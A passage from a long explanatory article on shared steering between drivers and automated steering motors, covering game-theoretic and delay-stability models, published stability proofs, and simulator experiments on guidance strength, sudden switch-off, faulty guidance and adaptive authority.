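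| Each allows for the other (Nash) | 1 m right | 1 m left | Straight on |
| The driver leads (Stackelberg) | 0.6 m right | 0.8 m left | 0.2 m left |
| Each also counts the other's miss (cooperative) | None | None | Straight on |

Na and Cole's full simulation, with realistic car dynamics and a two-second look-ahead, shows the same pattern. When the driver and the machine gave equal weight to following their own paths and ignored each other, they steered in opposite directions and the car travelled midway between the two paths. When each compensated for the other, both steering angles grew, and the charts use a scale of 150° each way instead of 75°. Giving more weight to the driver's path brought the car closer to it but made the angles larger still. The car settled on the driver's path only when the driver kept correcting for the accumulated error, as the second term in the Michigan controller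 does for the motor.

Leading gives the driver a worse path because a driver who knows that the automation will counter part of every turn gets less from each degree of steering, and so steers less. The driver follows the desired path less closely but saves a good deal of effort, and in the one-step version their total cost falls from 2 to 1.8. That trade makes sense in the model, but a real driver with a pedestrian ahead would hardly care about saving effort at the wheel.

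The cooperative result is more troubling because neither side steers and the car heads for the pedestrian without anyone feeling a conflict. The equations include only the distance from each side's chosen path, not the pedestrian, so a compromise between two safe paths counts as a good result. A designer who judged shared steering by how little the driver and the motor opposed each other would give this arrangement the highest rating. Cooperation would be safe only if both sides agreed on one of the two paths.

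It is also unclear how closely these games describe people. Na and Cole model a driver who understands the car perfectly, which they say suits experts and people who know a particular car well. Each side in the three games also has to know the other's intended path. Na and Cole suggest that the driver could learn the machine's path from torque at the steering wheel, but a driver in a car with silent input mixing would have to guess it.

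*Theoretical and Experimental Investigation of Driver Noncooperative-Game Steering Control Behavior* examines both the Nash and the Stackelberg strategy as descriptions of how people respond to automated steering. Na and Cole (2022) tested the Nash version in *Experimental Evaluation of a Game-Theoretic Human Driver Steering Control Model*. *Modelling of a Human Driver’s Interaction with Vehicle Automated Steering* argues that cooperative theory may suit the task better, although researchers use it less. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) applies a Nash game to torques on a shared wheel and adds the individual driver's preferences. An equilibrium in any of these models means only that neither side gains by changing its steering alone. It does not guarantee that the car misses the pedestrian.

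### Two corrections for one error

Even when the driver and the automation agree completely about the path, delay can make their corrections dangerous. If a gust of wind leaves the steering wheel a few degrees away from the angle the road requires, both start correcting it, like the two bathers who each turn a tap and wait for the same hot water.

Let $e$ be the steering error in degrees. A driver who corrects at a rate proportional to the error they saw $\tau$ seconds ago follows the equation

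$$\frac{de}{dt} = -g\,e(t-\tau)$$

The *gain* $g$ measures how strongly a driver corrects an error. With a gain of 2 per second, a driver responds to a 3° error by turning the wheel back at 6° per second.

The correction causes trouble when it arrives a quarter of a swing late. The driver is then turning hardest, in response to the peak of the error, just as the error passes through zero. This carries the wheel equally far to the other side, and the swing repeats for ever. To find when this happens, try a steady swing $e = \sin\omega t$. The left side of the equation becomes $\omega\cos\omega t$. If the delay is a quarter of a swing, so that $\omega\tau = \pi/2$, the right side becomes $g\cos\omega t$. The two match when $\omega = g$, so the limit is

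$$g\tau = \frac{\pi}{2} \approx 1.57$$

If gain times delay is below 1.57, the swings die away, and if it is above 1.57, they grow.

When a driver steers alone with a gain of 2 per second and a delay of half a second, the product of gain and delay is 1.0. The driver overshoots slightly, but each swing is less than a quarter the size of the one before. If a second corrector with the same gain and delay joins in, the wheel receives both corrections, so the total gain is 4 and the product is 2.0. Each swing is then nearly twice as large as the last, and an error of 2° would exceed 25° after four swings, in about seven and a half seconds.

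The trouble arises when each driver makes the full correction, as if driving alone. They could also manage together if each made half the correction, since the total gain would be 2 again. Two people carrying a table share the load in a similar way without discussing it.

### A second corrector that helps

People who warn about shared steering sometimes conclude from such a calculation that any second corrector makes a car less stable. That doesn't follow, because a computer needn't be as slow as a person. Suppose the automation corrects the same error towards the same target with a gain of 3 and no delay:

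$$\frac{de}{dt} = -3\,e(t) - 2\,e(t-\tau)$$

The total gain is now 5, higher than in the unstable case, yet the error dies away however slowly the driver reacts. When the error reaches its largest size so far, the driver's late correction can push it further out at a rate of at most twice that size, because no earlier error was larger. The automation pulls it back at three times that size, so the error can't grow.

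Even an automation weaker than the driver helps. With a driver's gain of 2 and no automation, the driver's delay has to stay below 0.79 seconds. Adding an automation with a gain of 1 and no delay raises that limit to 1.21 seconds.

Every real machine has some delay, because cameras, computers and motors take time to work. The table shows the effect of small machine delays when the driver has a gain of 2 and a delay of half a second.

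| Second corrector | Its gain (per second) | Its delay | What happens to the swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | Die away |
| A copy of the driver | 2 | 0.5 s | Grow |
| Automation | 3 | None | Die away |
| Automation | 3 | 0.1 s | Die away |
| Automation | 3 | 0.3 s | Grow |

The automation with a gain of 3 stops helping at a delay of about 0.27 seconds, which is close to the delays in real equipment. In the Michigan simulator, a plan takes 0.3 seconds to compute and is used for another 0.3, so the motor follows a plan based on information between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds old. That needn't make the car swing, because the planner predicts where the car will be and a faster controller moves the wheel towards the planned angles. But a designer can't assume that computer-run automation is quick.

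The calculation also assumes that the driver and the automation share a target, which affects where the wheel settles but not whether it is stable. If the driver aims for 30° left and the undelayed automation for 30° right, with gains of 2 and 3, the wheel still settles smoothly, at 6° to the right. This is the average of the two targets weighted by gain, just as the average in the spring example was weighted by stiffness.

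### What the equation leaves out

The equation describes only the steering angle, but a driver cares about where the car is on the road. The steering angle changes the car's direction, which then changes its position, so an error takes longer to appear and longer to correct. Someone who steered only by their distance from the middle of the lane would weave from side to side even with no delay, because the car would still be pointing across the lane when it reached the middle. Drivers avoid this by also watching the car's direction. At higher speeds, the same turn of the wheel moves the car sideways much sooner.

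*Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* separates a driver's slow decisions from their quick reflexes. After a processing delay, the model driver decides on a steering angle from the view of the road. Their arms then resist any departure from that angle without waiting for a new decision, so a motor making a helpful correction may first have to overcome the driver's reflexes. Drivers also look ahead. On a bend they can start turning before any error appears, which makes up for much of their delay, but they can't see a gust of wind coming.

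The most important omission is that people change their gain. In the 1960s the American engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues studied people who were controlling aircraft and simulated vehicles, and summarised the results in the *crossover model*. They found that a person adjusts their own responses until person and vehicle together behave much like a single simple system, at least for the speeds of movement that matter most for control:

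$$Y_p Y_v \approx \frac{\omega_c\,e^{-\tau s}}{s}$$

Here $Y_p$ stands for the person's response, $Y_v$ for the vehicle's, and $s$ is the variable engineers use to describe responses at different frequencies. When the person uses this response to correct an error, we get the delay equation above, with the crossover frequency $\omega_c$ as the gain. That equation is therefore a fair description of someone steering against small random disturbances. If the vehicle becomes twice as responsive, the person steers about half as much, so the combined response stays roughly the same.

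The same adjustment should protect a driver whose car starts correcting alongside them. Some evidence supports this. When the Tokyo researchers fitted their model to 14 people in a simulator, most used less torque for a given intended angle when the guidance was on.

But adjusting may not be enough. In the unstable example, a driver who halves their gain from 2 to 1 lowers the total from 4 to 3 and the product to 1.5, only just below the limit. To bring the product back to a comfortable 1.0, the driver would have to stop correcting altogether. Adjusting also takes time. When the automation switches on in the middle of a correction, the driver is still steering as hard as they would alone, and when it switches off, the driver is used to steering less.

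### What a stability proof assumes

Engineers have published mathematical proofs that particular designs are stable. Wang and colleagues outline the usual approach, in which engineers write equations for the car and another equation that turns what the driver sees into steering. They insert the driver's equation into the car's to get a single system whose only free input is the automation's command. Standard methods can then show whether disturbances die away. The result applies to a real driver only to the extent that the person steers as the equation predicts.

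In *A Lateral Control Assistant for the Dynamic Model of Vehicles*, Jiang and Astolfi describe a system with eight changing quantities, including the car's position in the lane, its direction, the steering angle and two internal states of the driver. They combine these into one number, a *Lyapunov function*, which is zero when the car is driving as it should and grows as the car departs from that. The number is like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the ball always loses height, it must come to rest at the bottom. They choose the assisting torque so that the number never increases.

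Their assistant acts only when it is needed. It switches on when the number rises above an upper threshold, switches off when the number falls below a lower one, and stays as it was in between. This method, called *hysteresis*, reduces oscillation. Thermostats use it to stop boilers from switching on and off every few seconds. In a simulated 50-metre-radius bend, the assistant switched off after 6.1 seconds, and the car's largest departure from the middle of the lane was less than 15% of what it was without help.

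Jiang and Astolfi's proof assumes that, for typical values of the car and driver parameters, a suitable Lyapunov function exists for the system without assistance. This amounts to assuming that the driver can already steer the car stably alone. The proof therefore shows that the assistant keeps a competent driver within set limits, but not that it can stabilize the steering of a driver who is making the car swing. Their driver model also includes gradual lags of around a tenth of a second, but no pure delay of the kind that caused the growing swings above.

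*Shared steering control between a driver and an automation* (2013) analyses stability when the driver's behaviour varies around the driver model, and reports that the design avoided poor stability over a large range of variation. Nearly all the evidence for that range is mathematical, because the experiment tested only one person, in a simulator that didn't move. *Systematic H2/H∞ haptic shared control synthesis for cars, parameterized by sharing level* describes a method that ensures stability however the designer divides the steering between driver and automation, but it too relies on a model of the driver. *Shared lateral control with on-line adaptation of the automation degree* represents the driver's activity by an extra term in the car's equations and uses Lyapunov methods to cover a wide range of speeds.

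These results are reliable only to the extent that the driver models fit real people, and the Tokyo experiment gives one measure of that fit. The fitted model matched the drivers' torque with an average score of 76% when they steered alone and 69% when the guidance was on. The researchers attributed the drop to the complicated interaction between the driver and the guidance. The model was therefore less accurate during shared steering, the situation that the proofs have to cover. All 14 participants were also healthy men driving at a fixed 60 km/h and trying to keep to the middle of the lane, and the model might fit a startled or sleepy driver much worse. A proof that allows for wide variation in driver behaviour offers some protection, but only if the driver stays within the range it assumes.

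"Stability" can also describe a line of traffic. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) proves *string stability*, meaning that a disturbance doesn't grow as it passes from one car to the next. A driver and a motor could still work against each other at the wheel of a car in such a line. The study models the driver's behaviour as switching at random between patterns, which is more realistic than a single fixed driver. In its simulations, settings that reduced the automation's effort made the ride more comfortable but the traffic less stable.

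None of these proofs shows how to resolve a disagreement between the driver and the assistant about where to go. Jiang and Astolfi's assistant steers the car back to one reference path, normally the middle of the lane. They say that a driver who wants to change lanes has to switch it off, unless separate planning software supplies a new path. A driver who swerves around the van has no time for either. The driver would be pushing against the assistant, and the proof of stability assumes that the driver is trying to stay in the lane.

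## What have driving experiments with shared steering found?

A stability proof models the driver as an equation, so it can't show how a person reacts when the wheel starts to pull. Since the early 2000s, researchers have studied this by having people steer with motorised wheels, nearly always in simulators. In most of these experiments the guidance had a fixed strength, so the same steering error always produced the same torque, whatever the driver was doing.

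### A light spring on the wheel

In *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface* (2005), Griffiths and Gillespie asked eleven people to follow the centre line of a winding road on a computer monitor, with and without a motor helping them steer. The simulated car always moved at 15 mph (24 km/h), and the participants steered with one hand. The motor pulled the wheel like a weak spring towards the angle that would take the car to a point on the line 10 metres ahead. The pull never exceeded 0.82 newton-metres, equivalent to hanging a little over 400 grams from the rim, so the participants could overpower it.

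Thirty orange cylinders stood on the centre line in each drive. The automation couldn't detect them and would have driven through every one. The participants knew that they alone were responsible for steering round the cylinders.

Between the cylinders, the guidance cut the car's typical distance from the line by 30%, from 68 centimetres to 47. The researchers then blanked the screen, and participants had to press a key to see the road for one second at a time. With guidance, they looked at the road 29% less but followed the line 41% more closely. In the last test, participants could see the road but also had to identify which of three loudspeakers had just sounded. They answered 18 milliseconds faster with guidance.

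Answering 18 milliseconds faster hardly matters on a road, because a car at 50 km/h covers only 25 centimetres in that time. The blank screen is better evidence that guidance frees attention. *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* also cites experiments in which guidance helped people keep their lane in dense fog and made tired or distracted drivers less likely to leave it. One would hope for a benefit in these situations, because the driver can't see the road well or isn't watching it.

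### Less turning, more pushing

In *Haptic shared control*, Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) describe steering guidance for bends that they developed in Delft. Their automation predicted the car's position 0.7 seconds ahead and followed a path that cut corners, as people do. The wheel also became stiffer as the car strayed, so the strength of the guidance wasn't strictly fixed. Drivers kept further from the edges of the lane and steered less. In an experiment with 42 people of varying age and driving experience, guidance in bends reduced steering activity by 16%.

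Turning the wheel less does not necessarily save effort, because drivers can push it harder at the same time. In another simulator experiment, 32 people drove at a steady 100 km/h along an empty lane with gentle bends. When a motor continuously guided them towards the middle of the lane, they turned the wheel 32% more slowly on average than without help, but pushed it 32% harder. The extra push was only 0.2 newton-metres, or about 100 grams of force at the rim, and the drivers still rated their workload as lower with the motor's help.

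Doubling the strength of the guidance raised the average push only a little more, but it led some drivers to fight the motor and others to almost let go of the wheel. *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control*, a study from Tokyo, also found similar differences among its 14 drivers, and those who relied more on the guidance tended to reduce their own steering more.

The experiment with 32 drivers also shows how much the driver and the guidance each contributed. With normal guidance and nobody touching the wheel, the car would have averaged 29 centimetres from the middle of the lane. Unaided drivers averaged 23 centimetres, and drivers with the guidance averaged 16. Each must have corrected errors that the other would have left, which is good evidence that a driver and a machine can steer better together than either can alone. With the guidance at double strength, the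 car would have averaged 16 centimetres without a driver and averaged 14 with one, so the driver added very little.

Drivers can push against the motor even on an empty road, when both they and the automation want to stay in the lane. In *Understanding and reducing conflicts between driver and haptic shared control*, Boink, van Paassen and colleagues (2014) suspected that this happened because the automation's standard way of taking a bend differed slightly from each driver's own. They adjusted its settings to match each driver. The automation's steering angles then agreed better with the driver's, but the torques hardly fell, because the two still differed in timing and in where they placed the car in the lane.

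A small difference in timing is enough to cause a push of this size, even if neither the driver nor the automation makes a mistake. Suppose both plan to turn the wheel 20° over two seconds, but the automation starts half a second earlier. While both are turning, their target angles differ by 5°. If the motor has a stiffness of 2 newton-metres per radian, as in the earlier van example, a driver who keeps to their own timing feels a push of about 0.17 newton-metres.

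### Obstacles in the machine's path

In Griffiths and Gillespie's first test, the participants hit 2 of 330 cylinders without guidance and 10 with it. They hit 6 without guidance and 21 with it in the test with the blank screen, and 12 and 15 in the test with the loudspeakers. Across the three tests, they hit 20 of 990 cylinders without guidance and 46 with it. The motor improved the part of the steering that the automation could do, but the drivers, who had to avoid the cylinders themselves, hit more than twice as many with guidance.

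Griffiths and Gillespie point out that the cylinders stood exactly where the motor was pulling, which made the test hard on the guidance. But real obstacles, such as a stopped delivery van, can also be in the middle of a lane. They also say that the harm disappeared when people had only glimpses of the road or a second task. This is fair for the loudspeaker test, where the small rise in hits could easily be chance. In the blank-screen test, however, hits more than tripled, and the rise was significant in one of their two statistical tests.

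Part of the reason may be that the drivers looked less. They asked for glimpses of the road at a steady rate, whether or not a cylinder was near, and guidance lowered that rate. But hits also rose in the first test, where the road was always visible, so fewer glimpses can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest switching off the guidance and sounding a warning when the car detects an obstacle. That would help only with obstacles the car detects, and in this experiment it detected none.

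### The case against continuous guidance

In *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations* (2011), de Winter and Dodou used the extra collisions as one argument against continuous guidance. They accept that it improves routine driving, but point out that some of this improvement is inevitable, because a driver who goes along with the motor or lets go of the wheel gets the machine's accuracy. If accuracy and low effort were the goal, full automation would provide more of both. Road safety depends more on the moments when the automation gets a bend wrong, fails to detect an obstacle or switches off.

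De Winter and Dodou expect guidance to leave drivers badly prepared for moments when it is wrong. A driver who has spent an hour giving way to small pushes must suddenly recognise that one of them is wrong and resist it, perhaps without knowing who is supposed to be in charge. Over months, the driver may also lose the skill of steering by sight alone. De Winter and Dodou predict that overreliance will be worse with shared steering than with full automation. Under full automation a driver knows that the job is to supervise, whereas a guiding wheel encourages the driver to go along with it.

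Much of the evidence comes from outside driving. In one experiment, people reached for targets while a robotic device pushed their hand sideways. They learned to compensate, and when the push stopped without warning, their hand curved in the opposite direction. In another experiment, people learned to move a lever to a target they couldn't see. For one group, a block stopped the lever at the right place in 83% of practice trials, and for the other, the block appeared less and less often. The first group did worse once the block was gone, especially the next day.

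The lever is a weak comparison because nobody could push through the block, whereas drivers can overpower the guidance. The robotic device is closer to a motorised wheel. De Winter and Dodou acknowledge that little research had tested their concern in cars. They advise helping drivers only when they leave acceptable limits, for example when the car is half a metre from the middle of the lane. If a serious collision is imminent, they suggest that it might be better for the automation to take over completely, without letting the driver override it.

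Abbink and colleagues expect shared steering to help drivers keep their skills and catch the automation's mistakes. They concede that nobody had proved either benefit, that researchers usually compared guidance with unaided driving rather than with full automation, and that many experiments assumed the automation was perfect. In the 2022 debate, Abbink argued again that shared steering would help drivers catch the automation's mistakes.

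### When the guidance suddenly stops

The experiment with 32 drivers tested the worry about sudden withdrawal and the proposed remedy. Each person drove once without guidance, once with the normal continuous guidance and once with the double-strength version. They also tried two versions that pushed only when the car was about to move more than half a metre from the middle of the lane. One stopped pushing as soon as the car was back within half a metre, and the other kept pushing until the car was within 10 centimetres of the middle.

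Near the end of each drive, the guidance switched off without warning, 1.5 seconds before a bend. The table compares that bend with an identical one earlier in the drive. The figures are averages across the drivers.

| Guidance | Average distance from the middle before the switch-off | Largest distance in the earlier bend | Largest distance in the bend after the switch-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 cm | 44 cm | 46 cm |
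| Beyond half a metre only | 21 cm | 42 cm | 46 cm |
| Beyond half a metre, then back to 10 cm | 19 cm | 37 cm | 48 cm |
| Continuous | 16 cm | 34 cm | 56 cm |
| Continuous, double strength | 14 cm | 27 cm | 68 cm |

Drivers with the strongest guidance steered most accurately while it was on and, as predicted, least accurately when it suddenly stopped, although only the double-strength result clearly differs from unaided driving. Drivers who had been pushing harder against continuous guidance tended to stray further towards the inside of the bend in the three seconds after it stopped. This fits the earlier example of a driver who aims past the target to overcome a motor.

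The lane was 3.6 metres wide, so a car 1.8 metres wide and 68 centimetres off centre would still be about 20 centimetres inside the line. The after-effect also faded quickly. But 68 centimetres is an average, and some drivers strayed further.

The *time to line crossing* is roughly how long a car would take to leave its lane if its current motion continued. Its lowest value was 3.7 seconds after the double-strength guidance stopped, compared with about 2.4 seconds for people driving unaided before the switch-off. The researchers took this as a sign that losing continuous guidance is less dangerous than driving without it.

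This comparison makes the guidance look better than it was. The unaided drivers' figure is the lowest in about six and a half minutes, while the figure after the switch-off is the lowest in 14 seconds, and a longer drive gives more chances for a low value. In the same bend, the unaided drivers' lowest values averaged 5.2 seconds.

Guidance that acted only when the car was more than half a metre from the lane centre left no detectable after-effect, and it prevented large errors as well as continuous guidance did. It kept the car less precisely centred, which hardly matters inside a lane. Some drivers found the simpler version annoying and hard to interpret because the motor kept switching on and off. The car was beyond half a metre only about 3% of the time, so most people didn't notice when the guidance had switched off, and they could have driven on for a long time believing that it would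 still correct them. They usually did notice the loss of continuous guidance.

### When the guidance is wrong

Faulty guidance can push the car towards an obstacle, whereas a motor that switches off leaves the driver with a free wheel. In *Correct and faulty driver support from shared haptic control during evasive maneuvers* (Mulder and Abbink, 2011), people in a simulator had to swerve round obstacles 1.4 seconds away. They hit the obstacle in 21.2% of cases without guidance, 15.2% with correct guidance and 64.7% with faulty guidance.

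These figures allow a rough estimate of how reliable the guidance would have to be. If it fails in a proportion $p$ of such emergencies, it reduces the total number of collisions when

$$0.152(1-p) + 0.647p < 0.212 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p < 0.12$$

The guidance could therefore fail in almost one emergency in eight and still prevent more collisions than it caused. A good record in ordinary traffic wouldn't prove that a car meets this standard, because a sudden obstacle is the sort of thing that automation may miss. The benefit is also less certain than the harm. Percentages like these could come from as few as 33 swerves, with 7 hits unaided and 5 with guidance, and a difference of two hits could easily be due to chance.

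Mulder and Abbink put the hit rate for failed full automation at 100%, presumably with nobody intervening. Compared with that rate, drivers with their hands on the wheel avoided about a third of the hits that would have happened with the machine alone.

Researchers in Michigan used a simulator to compare shared steering with an autopilot, an "active safety" arrangement, and the person and the automation each driving alone. The person and the automation together did worst with the autopilot when the automation was at fault, and worst with active safety when the person was at fault. Shared steering gave the best results overall. Combining the two drivers reduced collisions when one of them was at fault, but occasionally led to a collision when neither was.

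Both experiments count against de Winter and Dodou's prediction that overreliance would be worse with shared steering than with full automation. They don't refute it, because complacency may take weeks of trouble-free driving to develop, far longer than a simulator session. The broader argument still holds, because Mulder and Abbink's drivers gained 6 percentage points from correct guidance but lost more than 43 from faulty guidance, and measuring lane keeping on an empty road could not have revealed that loss.

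Drivers struggle with a wrong push partly because it carries little information. Vreugdenhil, Barendswaard and colleagues (2019), in *Complementing Haptic Shared Control with visual feedback for obstacle avoidance*, point out that torque on the wheel can show what the automation is doing now but not what it will do in a few seconds. They designed a display that showed the car's predicted path and the paths it could still take at its current speed. In a simulator, 26 people avoided obstacles that appeared either 1.85 or 4.7 seconds away, using the torque guidance, the display or both.

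With both the guidance and the display, people steered less on straight roads and liked the system better than with guidance alone. They also passed the obstacles with slightly smaller margins. The researchers think the display helped drivers anticipate more accurately where their steering would take the car. If so, the smaller margins could reflect better judgement, but they would still leave less room if the obstacle were a person who moved.

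Another simulator experiment found a similar trade-off when people resumed steering after automated driving, during which they had been busy with another task. Guidance made their paths steadier than an ordinary handover did, but they passed closer to obstacles. The conflict between driver and motor was greater in urgent manoeuvres than in calm ones. A motor that smooths steering may also weaken a sharp turn that the driver needs to make.

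### From the simulator to the road

Griffiths and Gillespie described their set-up as far removed from actual driving, and newer experiments have some of the same limits. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares unaided driving, shared steering and traded control on a simulated rural road. The car always travels at 50 km/h, and participants have no control over the pedals. This is a sensible way to isolate steering, but many drivers would brake first on seeing a stopped van.

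An experiment in which the computer sets the speed also can't detect whether drivers would respond to the guidance by going faster. Drivers often adapt to an assistance system in ways that reduce its safety benefit. If guidance makes a bend feel easier, they may take it faster and end up with no more safety margin than before.

Most of these simulators stand still, so the driver can't feel the car begin to swerve. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), which uses shared steering to teach racing skills, added small hills and grass fields to the scenery to help people sense their speed. In a real car, a driver might feel a wrong steering movement sooner and respond faster than these experiments suggest. Real danger could also make the driver grip the wheel harder, which would change how it responds to the motor.

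The participants were also unusual. The 48 people in the racing experiment were 23 years old on average, 38 of them were men, and 32 had previously taken part in tests related to shared control. The 32 drivers whose guidance switched off were all aged 23 to 38. An older driver with weaker arms might find the same motor much harder to overpower.

Those 32 people spent just over seven minutes with each kind of guidance, but a customer would use it for years. Long use might deepen the dependence that de Winter and Dodou fear. Drivers might also learn where the system fails, as seems to happen with adaptive cruise control, whose longer-term owners know its limits better.

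Results that follow from simple mechanics should carry over best from simulators to real cars. In both, a motor that pulls towards the middle of the lane will help a driver stay there and resist one who wants to leave. The test-track experiment with the parked car fits this. The collision percentages are much less likely to carry over, because they depend on the speed, warning time and motor strength that the researchers chose.

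## Can the machine's authority be adjusted so that it does not fight the driver?

In the earlier spring example, the driver aimed 30° left and the motor 30° right, and the wheel settled at 10° left. If the motor's stiffness dropped from 2 newton-metres per radian to 0.5, the wheel would settle at 23° left, much closer to the driver's target. If it rose to 8, the wheel would settle at 10° right. Guidance of fixed strength can't be soft when the driver is right and stiff when the automation is right.

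Engineers have therefore tried to vary the motor's authority, but it is difficult to find a signal for when to change it. Some designs use the danger the car is in, and others use the driver's hands or apparent intention. Two other approaches avoid this problem for most of a journey, one by copying the way people steer and the other by leaving the driver alone until a crash threatens.

### A wheel that stiffens near the edge of the lane

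Drivers tolerate small steering errors and correct them when the car gets close to leaving its lane. Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019), in *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority*, designed guidance that allows the same errors. Its motor acts as a soft spring while the car is at least two seconds from leaving its lane, and stiffens as the time falls below that. They chose two seconds because earlier research had found that drivers on a straight road correct their steering about 1.3 seconds before they would cross the line.

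If $t$ is the time to lane crossing in seconds, $K_0$ the lowest stiffness and $\Delta K$ the most that the software can add, the rule between two seconds and zero is

$$K = K_0 + \Delta K\left(1+\cos\frac{(t+2)\pi}{4}\right)$$

The highest stiffness was three times the lowest. The cosine made the rise gradual, so the wheel was 1.6 times as stiff as normal with one second left and 2.2 times as stiff with half a second left. In an earlier attempt, Abbink and Mulder made stiffness depend on the distance from a reference line in the lane. This increased the conflict, because the motor also resisted harmless departures from the line.

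Zwaan and his colleagues built two versions. In the symmetric version, the wheel is stiff in both directions when the car is close to the right-hand line. In the asymmetric version, the wheel resists only turns towards the line, so the driver can steer back freely.

Fourteen people drove a simulator at 86 km/h round 16 gentle bends, in a lane that alternated between 3.6 and 2.2 metres wide. They also drove with the stiffness fixed at its lowest and highest values. Zwaan's master's thesis, *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control* (2018), gives the fuller results. In bends where the lane was wide, people pushed against the motor 30% of the time with the highest fixed stiffness, compared with 11% under the other settings. Where the lane was narrow, they reversed their steering less often with the adaptive versions than with the lowest fixed stiffness, which suggests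 that the extra stiffness steadied them.

The 2019 paper concludes that adaptive stiffness reduces conflict while keeping the safety benefits of a stiff wheel. The experiment did show less conflict, but it found hardly any safety benefit from stiffness itself. Every kind of guidance gave larger safety margins than unaided driving, and the soft spring did about as well as the stiff one. The only significant difference was in narrow bends, where the symmetric version did better than the soft spring. So the results show that a permanently stiff wheel is a bad idea, but they give little evidence that stiffening the wheel in danger is worthwhile.

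The top setting may have been too weak to have an effect. Holding the wheel 20° away from the automation's angle took about half a newton-metre, or a quarter of a kilogram of force at the rim. The automation also cut bends more sharply than the drivers did, so following it more closely could bring the car nearer to the line. The symmetric and asymmetric versions gave indistinguishable results, probably because their average stiffness differed by only about 10% even in the narrow lane.

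Time to lane crossing also measures only one kind of danger. A driver who pulls out round a van is about to cross a line, and the wheel becomes stiffest at that moment. Zwaan stopped the stiffness from rising further at the line, because a driver may have a reason to leave the lane that the software doesn't understand. A driver can easily overcome a spring as soft as Zwaan's, but one strong enough to stop a sleepy driver from drifting off the road would also hinder an alert driver swerving round an obstacle.

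### Reading the driver's hands

A firm grip might mean that the driver is determined to steer and the motor should push less, or that the driver is in trouble and needs more help. The Tokyo researchers who measured forearm muscle activity tested both rules on ten people making a double lane change in a simulator. Guidance that weakened as the grip tightened gave drivers less work and a lower risk of leaving the lane than unaided driving or guidance of fixed strength.

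Izadi (2022), in *Towards Explainable Robots*, a doctoral thesis from the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, used the same rule with a force sensor on the steering wheel. His software placed the driver's grip on a scale between the weakest and strongest that the person had shown in trial runs. It then looked ahead and chose the motor's stiffness and damping to keep a weighted total as small as possible:

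$$w_h\,\|\hat\theta_h-\theta\| + w_a\,\|\theta_a-\theta\| + w_\tau\,\|\tau\|$$

Here $\theta$ is the actual steering angle, $\hat\theta_h$ is the software's estimate of the angle the driver wants, $\theta_a$ is the automation's target angle, and $\tau$ is the torque with which the driver and the automation oppose each other. With the loosest grip, the automation's path had a weight $w_a$ of 0.99 and the driver's had 0.01. The firmest grip reversed these weights, and there were three steps in between. Izadi compared this *adaptive* scheme with an *assistive* one, which always gave the driver's path a weight of 0.9, and an *active-safety* one, which always gave it 0.1.

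Twenty-seven people drove a simulated vehicle at 47 km/h along a track with obstacles that appeared about three seconds ahead. On-screen messages told them which side to pass each obstacle on and whether to hold the wheel firmly or loosely. At six in ten obstacles, the automation steered toward the opposite side from the one in the message. The table shows how many obstacles the vehicle hit.

| Automation's side and driver's grip | Assistive | Active-safety | Adaptive |
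|---|---|---|---|
| Same side, firm grip | 5 of 108 | 5 of 108 | 0 of 108 |
| Same side, loose grip | 2 of 108 | 1 of 108 | 0 of 108 |
| Opposite sides, firm grip | 3 of 162 | 5 of 162 | 1 of 162 |
| Opposite sides, loose grip | 2 of 162 | 4 of 162 | 5 of 162 |
| Total | 12 of 540 | 15 of 540 | 6 of 540 |

(The thesis prints the adaptive total as 4, but its rows add up to 6.)

Izadi calls the adaptive scheme's advantage highly significant, which seems too confident for such small counts. If the adaptive and assistive schemes were equally safe, 18 hits would split at least as unevenly as 6 and 12 about one time in four. The clearance between vehicle and obstacle is better evidence. When the driver and the automation chose opposite sides, the vehicle swung out to about 1.5 metres beyond a safety boundary round the obstacle with the adaptive scheme, about 1 metre with the assistive scheme and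 less than half a metre with the active-safety scheme.

The adaptive scheme did worst when a driver with a loose grip wanted to pass on the opposite side from the software's path. The software treated the loose grip as consent and steered harder toward its own path. In Izadi's own statistical test, the adaptive scheme was significantly worse in this case, although he concludes that it was never significantly worse on any measure. A relaxed driver who suddenly saw a cyclist would face the same problem until their grip tightened.

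Because the messages told people how hard to grip, the experiment doesn't show that drivers naturally hold the wheel firmly when they are sure and loosely when they aren't. The software's estimate of the driver's path also relied on the side given in the instructions. In a real car, the software would have to infer which side the driver intends to take, and a grip sensor can't help with that, because people can squeeze a wheel equally hard whichever way they mean to turn.

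### Working out where the driver wants to go

The torque sensor in ordinary power steering does show direction. Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama (2015), in *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status*, used torque to tell a lane change from a steering error. They multiplied each side's torque by the car's sideways speed $v_y$:

$$P_d = T_d\,v_y \qquad\qquad P_a = T_a\,v_y$$

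The sign of each result shows whether the driver or the motor is helping or resisting the car's sideways movement. Suppose the car is moving left at 0.5 metres per second while the driver applies 2 newton-metres to the left and the motor applies 1 to the right. With left as positive, the driver's figure is 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the motor's is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. The opposite signs mean the two disagree, and the driver's positive figure means the driver is the one moving the car.

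The software then weakens the motor. If the driver continues towards the next lane, the software changes the target to the middle of that lane, so the motor begins to help with the movement it had been resisting. Nishimura and his colleagues report that people in a driving simulator could change lanes smoothly without significantly more effort, while the system still improved their lane keeping. This addresses an everyday annoyance with lane-keeping systems, which tend to resist drivers who change lanes without indicating.

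But the torque shows only what the driver is doing, so the software has to infer the reason. If a sleepy driver's arm slumps and pulls the wheel to the left, the two figures have the same signs as in a deliberate lane change. The motor would then weaken just when the driver needed it, and might even help the car into the next lane. Waiting longer would make the inference more reliable, but a car 1.8 metres wide that starts in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane and moves sideways at 0.5 metres per second reaches the line in only 1.8 seconds.

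Even if the software correctly guesses what the driver intends, the motor may help the driver make a mistake. For example, a driver may intend to change lanes without having noticed a motorcycle in the next lane. The software therefore also has to check whether the intended movement is safe, which is much of what the guardian systems described below do.

### Guidance that steers more like a person

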